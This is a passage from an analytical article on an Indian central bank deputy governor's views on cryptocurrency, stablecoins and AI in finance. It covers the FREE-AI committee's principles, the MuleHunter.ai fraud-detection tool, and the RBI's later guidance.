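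However, regulators can find the exchanges where people buy cryptocurrencies and make them check customers' identities and report suspicious trades. A ban could drive those customers to foreign or informal sellers that the authorities cannot see. This is probably the best argument for regulation, and the comparison with drugs does not refute it. Business Standard's *Costs and benefits* called the collapse of the FTX exchange later in 2022 "a cautionary tale". The collapse supports Sankar's warnings about losses, but FTX was also the kind of company a regulator could have supervised.

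His argument about the rupee was stronger, because identity checks would not stop savings from moving into other currencies. But this was a forecast, since Indian holdings were still small. Informal data, which the RBI did not vouch for, suggested that four in five accounts held less than 10,000 rupees.

### His case against stablecoins

A stablecoin issuer typically sells tokens for a dollar each and holds reserves to keep the price there. Sankar said in 2022 that stablecoins worried him more than bitcoin because they would work better as money. He discussed them again in a 2025 speech, *Stablecoins*, which the Reserve Bank of India dates to 12 December, matching press reports from that day. The BIS dates it to 1 December.

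His main premise was that modern money depends on the state and has "singleness", meaning that people can exchange every form of it at face value. A rupee in the bank, for example, is worth a rupee in cash. He argued that hundreds of competing stablecoins, issued by private companies, could break that parity. He also doubted that the main issuers unconditionally promised to repay holders.

Sankar accepted that stablecoins might make international payments faster and perhaps cheaper. But he thought countries could get the same benefit by linking their CBDCs or payment systems such as UPI. Within India, UPI was already fast and cheap.

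He repeated his warnings about deposits, interest rates and exchange controls, and added one about lost government income. If an issuer invests $100 of reserves in bonds that pay 4%, it earns $4 a year, and the holders of its coins may get nothing. When a central bank issues banknotes, the equivalent profit goes to the government. He said rupee stablecoins would reduce the danger to exchange controls but leave most of the other problems. He concluded that state-issued money could do everything stablecoins do, and do it better.

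Gurumurthy published his reply the next day. He argued that stablecoins already allow things that are difficult with ordinary money, such as instant transfers abroad at any hour and payments triggered by software. He added that if people elsewhere adopt dollar stablecoins, Indians may start using them anyway, and India will have had no say in the rules. He also pointed out that bank deposits are private money too, and that singleness comes from regulation and the way banks settle payments.

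Sankar had partly answered this in 2021, when he said that deposits work because banks are licensed and repay them at par. But that leaves open why India could not impose the same conditions on a stablecoin issuer. Gurumurthy also accused him of treating the loss of bank deposits as fatal when stablecoins cause it but manageable when a CBDC does. Sankar had discussed the CBDC risk at length in 2021, but his main reassurance was that a CBDC pays no interest, which would apply equally to a stablecoin that pays none.

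Gurumurthy is less persuasive when he calls the argument unfalsifiable because it presents stablecoins as both marginal today and dangerous if they succeed, since both can be true. Sankar's warnings about scale remain reasonable, but they support strict limits at least as well as outright rejection.

### Where India's policy stands

The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had been more open earlier in 2025, saying that countries would have to "prepare to engage with" innovations such as stablecoins. But Business Recorder (2025) reported on the day of Sankar's speech that the government had not followed Japan and the European Union in writing laws for cryptocurrencies. This still appears to have been the case when he left in May 2026, and there is no sign of a change since. India taxes cryptocurrencies but has neither banned nor fully regulated them.

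The RBI is still expanding the e-rupee. According to Telangana Today, it plans more welfare schemes and a cross-border pilot, and has joined two BIS projects on international CBDC payments, Rialto and the second phase of Mandala. In August 2026 Sankar's successor, Rohit Jain, said the e-rupee was already in use for real transactions, although it was still called a pilot (*CBDC Digital Rupee*, Business Standard Hindi edition, 2026).

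## What did he say about artificial intelligence in finance?

Sankar thought banks should adopt AI with safeguards built in from the start, and that people and institutions should be accountable for its decisions. He set this out most fully in a speech on 7 October 2025 at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai. The speech drew heavily on FREE-AI, a committee report on AI in finance that the RBI had published eight weeks earlier. Other senior RBI officials made most of the same points. He mentioned fears about superintelligent machines but chose not to discuss them.

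### The benefits he named

Sankar (2025) began his speech, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, with lending. Banks usually judge borrowers by their past loans, which many Indians do not have. Only about a quarter of Indian adults have access to formal credit, according to *Balancing Innovation and Prudence* by his fellow deputy governor Rao (2025). AI could assess the rest using other records, such as utility payments and everyday transactions.

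Sankar also expected AI to spot fraud as it happened, by picking out unusual payments from very large amounts of data. Automated monitoring would help banks find suspicious transactions and comply with the rules faster. AI could also let customers deal with a bank in their own language and give small investors automated advice they could afford.

Most of this was still a forecast. An RBI survey in early 2025 found that only 127 of 612 banks and other financial firms were using or developing AI (*FREE-AI Committee Report*, 2025). Those firms mostly used it for simple jobs such as answering routine customer queries.

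### The risks and how they arise

The first risk he named was biased data. If a bank has rarely lent in a district, its records contain few borrowers there who repaid. A model trained on those records may give new applicants from the district low scores, and the bank will keep refusing them. Sankar said that even small biases could shut out whole groups and would be hard to find in a model whose workings nobody could see.

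That opacity is also a problem when a bank turns a customer away, because the bank typically has to give a reason and cannot do so if nobody knows why the model rejected the customer. Auditors and regulators cannot check the decision either. Sankar concluded that this might limit where banks could use such models.

He also warned that it might be unclear who was responsible for a harmful decision. The FREE-AI committee gave the example of a model biased by poor training data, where the fault could lie with the bank, the developer or whoever supplied the data. Sankar thought the law would always struggle to keep up with the technology. Staff who relied too much on automation might also step in too late.

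He warned of herding in markets. If many traders use similar models, the models may all sell at once, and the fall in prices may prompt more selling. The committee cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped erase nearly $1 trillion of market value within minutes. The crash shows how fast automated selling can spread, but it predates modern AI, so it is weaker evidence that AI models would behave alike.

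The survey suggests that the concerns about bias and opacity were well founded. Of the 127 firms with AI, 15% used tools to interpret their models' results and 14% monitored performance in real time. About a third checked for bias, but only during development.

### His remedies

Sankar wanted to avoid both very rigid rules, which would discourage experiments and leave AI to the largest companies, and unchecked adoption, which could let weaknesses build up unseen until they caused a crisis. Informist's *RBI Sankar says AI may pose unprecedented threat if left unattended* (2025) described his aim as a middle ground between "light-touch" and rigid regulation.

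He recommended that firms stress-test their models, try to break them before criminals do, and have independent auditors examine them. He said firms should plan these safeguards at the design stage, because adding them after something had gone wrong would be too late. He also wanted to keep untested AI away from critical financial infrastructure.

"People First", a principle he took from FREE-AI, meant that technology should serve human needs. On accountability, he said that AI "can inform decisions, but it cannot own them". He wanted the public to learn about AI's uses and risks, much as India already teaches them about money.

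He proposed to do all this in phases:

- **Short term:** train staff, raise awareness and set up basic risk controls.
- **Medium term:** follow the FREE-AI principles, and use AI more in lending and in the supervision of banks.
- **Long term:** make India a global hub for responsible AI in finance.

The plan had no dates. It relied partly on the industry to write its own standards and codes of conduct, and Sankar did not say who would enforce them. He was far more permissive about AI than about cryptocurrencies, probably because a bank using AI is a licensed company that the RBI can hold responsible.

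### MuleHunter.ai

Sankar's main example of the RBI's own work was the Innovation Hub's MuleHunter.ai. It looks for mule accounts, which are bank accounts that fraudsters use to move stolen money. Their owners are often unsuspecting, according to the hub's newsletter (2025). A fraudster might persuade a victim to send 50,000 rupees to a student's account, then move the money through three more accounts before the victim notices, leaving a trail back to the student.

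Banks traditionally looked for such accounts with fixed rules, for example by flagging transfers above a certain size. Fraudsters can learn the rules and stay within them. MuleHunter.ai uses machine learning to find suspicious patterns instead. According to Rajesh George (2026) in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi, it takes account of rapid transfers, customers' devices and internet addresses, and fake identity documents, and sends banks alerts in real time.

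Two large public sector banks had tried the tool by the time the RBI announced it in December 2024, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Introduces AI to Curb Financial Frauds*. In October 2025 Sankar said about 20 banks were using it. The following month Governor Sanjay Malhotra said the number was "quite near" 20, so Sankar probably rounded up. The tool was then detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to Rediff's *RBI Governor: Mule Hunter Tool Success in Fraud Detection*.

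Sankar said MuleHunter.ai was more accurate than the older systems and raised few false alarms, but he gave no figures. The RBI has declined to release data on the accounts it has identified, saying it holds the information in confidence for the banks. The error rate matters because a bank may restrict an account that the tool flags. If 5% of 20,000 alerts a month were wrong, they would affect 1,000 innocent customers.

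In April 2026, days before Sankar left, the government's financial services secretary urged banks to adopt the tool, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026). Saha's *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (2026) reported that banks can also check new customers' names against data on known mules. In November 2026 the RBI gave payments banks, which take deposits but do not lend, a standard procedure for identifying and restricting suspected mule accounts, effective July 2027, according to Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026).

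### FREE-AI

The RBI announced the FREE-AI committee on 6 December 2024, the same day it announced MuleHunter.ai, and set it up on 26 December, according to its press release on the report (2025). Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired the committee. The seven other members included another AI professor, a lawyer, a senior official from the technology ministry, and executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft.

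The RBI published the committee's report on 13 August 2025. It has seven principles, which the committee called sutras:

| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | AI should strengthen public trust in finance. |
| People First | Humans have the final say, and customers know when they are dealing with AI. |
| Innovation over Restraint | Other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution. |
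| Fairness and Equity | AI should not discriminate, and should widen access to finance. |
| Accountability | Whoever deploys an AI system answers for its decisions. |
| Understandable by Design | Firms should be able to understand and explain the results. |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Systems should be secure, withstand failures and use energy efficiently. |

The committee also made 26 recommendations. Some would help firms adopt AI, through shared data, computing power and a place to test new systems. It suggested the RBI consider an initial fund of 50 billion rupees for this, and a further 10 billion a year for five years. Others would control the risks. The committee said each firm's board should approve an AI policy, and firms should keep a list of all their AI systems, report failures, and test riskier systems for weaknesses at least twice a year.

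The most debatable recommendation is that supervisors should normally let a bank fix a first AI failure without a penalty if it had followed the recommended safeguards. The bank would still always have to compensate customers harmed by its AI. The committee thought that punishing every error would discourage innovation, and that leniency would encourage firms to report problems early. However, one faulty model can harm many people before anyone corrects it. The committee excluded gross negligence and repeated breaches from the leniency.

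### Did he shape the report?

Six officials from the Fintech Department, which Sankar oversaw, organised meetings, researched the subject and helped draft the report. The department also surveyed 76 firms in depth and interviewed technology executives at 55 of them. Its chief general manager, Suvendu Pati, was the committee's member secretary.

Sankar was not a member of the committee. It thanked him for his "vision, insights, and valuable perspectives", which suggests that he discussed the work with its members. But it also thanked the governor and the executive director, P. Vasudevan, and such thanks are customary. There is no evidence that any principle or recommendation was his.

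### His speech on banks and technology

On 7 November 2025, a month after the AI speech, Sankar spoke at a State Bank of India conference in Mumbai. AI was a minor subject of this speech, *Transformational Technologies and Banking* (Sankar, 2025). He was more concerned that banks would adapt too slowly to new technology in general.

His evidence was UPI, which customers mostly associate with other companies' apps even though every payment goes through banks. Sankar thought banks had failed to see its potential, partly because their licences protected them from competition. He acknowledged that the app companies also had newer computer systems, wider data and much lower regulatory costs. Those advantages could explain much of the companies' success even if banks had recognised UPI's potential.

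He considered digital currencies and blockchain the fundamental threats to banks, because they might replace banks in creating money and verifying payments. He described these risks as "more conceptual than actual" for now. He advised banks to modernise their core computer systems, train staff and work with fintech companies. His October speech showed concern about careless use of new technology, but he also worried about banks being left behind.

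### How much was his own view?

Three other deputy governors gave speeches on AI within a year of Sankar's, and the four men clearly expressed a common RBI position. They all said AI could bring more people into the financial system, warned about bias and unexplained decisions, and insisted that humans remain accountable. They also warned that many firms relying on similar models could fail together.

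Sankar, Rao and Swaminathan differed mostly in emphasis. Rao, who oversaw bank regulation, spoke three weeks before Sankar and went into much more detail about lending. He also discussed dependence on outside suppliers and promised RBI guidelines on the risks of all the models that banks use. In *AI in finance*, Swaminathan (2026) told university students in April 2026 to judge AI by whether it improved inclusion, efficiency and trust.

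Murmu (2026), in *A Vision for Responsible AI, Resilient Banking*, was the most specific about customers' rights. He said in August 2026 that customers should know when they are dealing with a machine and be able to ask a person with real authority to review an important decision. His statement that "A machine may reach the decision; a person must own it" is very close to what Sankar had said ten months earlier. Shared staff may explain some of the overlap. Rao and Murmu both thanked an RBI official, Chandni Trehan Saluja, for help with their speeches.

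Sankar put more weight than the others on industry self-regulation and on the danger that strict rules would favour large firms. These ideas were not new either, since the FREE-AI committee had given industry bodies a role and proposed help for smaller lenders.

### Did he discuss risks beyond finance?

Sankar spoke only briefly about what AI could mean for humanity. He quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He noted that some experts feared misuse by "bad actors", and that others feared human existence would become irrelevant once machines reached superintelligence. He said he did not intend to dwell on these possibilities, and that his point was only that people should use AI responsibly.

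He also raised the question of jobs. He cited Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it creates intelligence itself. Sankar did not say whether he agreed, but he went further than Rao, Swaminathan and Murmu, whose speeches did not mention superintelligence.

### What the RBI has done since he left

The main step has been draft guidance on the models, including AI, that banks and other lenders use. The RBI (2026) published it on 24 June, seven weeks after Sankar left, and invited comments for a month. According to the Data Security Council of India (2026), an industry body, the guidance would require board oversight, human supervision of AI, and disclosure to customers when AI drives a financial decision.

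The RBI cited FREE-AI as part of the background, but the work began earlier, with a 2024 draft on models used in lending. It also came from the Department of Regulation, which Sankar never oversaw, so it fulfils Rao's promise more clearly than it fulfils anything Sankar proposed.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when Malhotra (2026) told banks in *Winning in the AI Era* not to wait. He asked them to list all their AI systems, adopt board-approved policies, explain important decisions to customers, test their systems and keep humans in control. All five requests closely follow FREE-AI. He did not mention the fund the committee had suggested.
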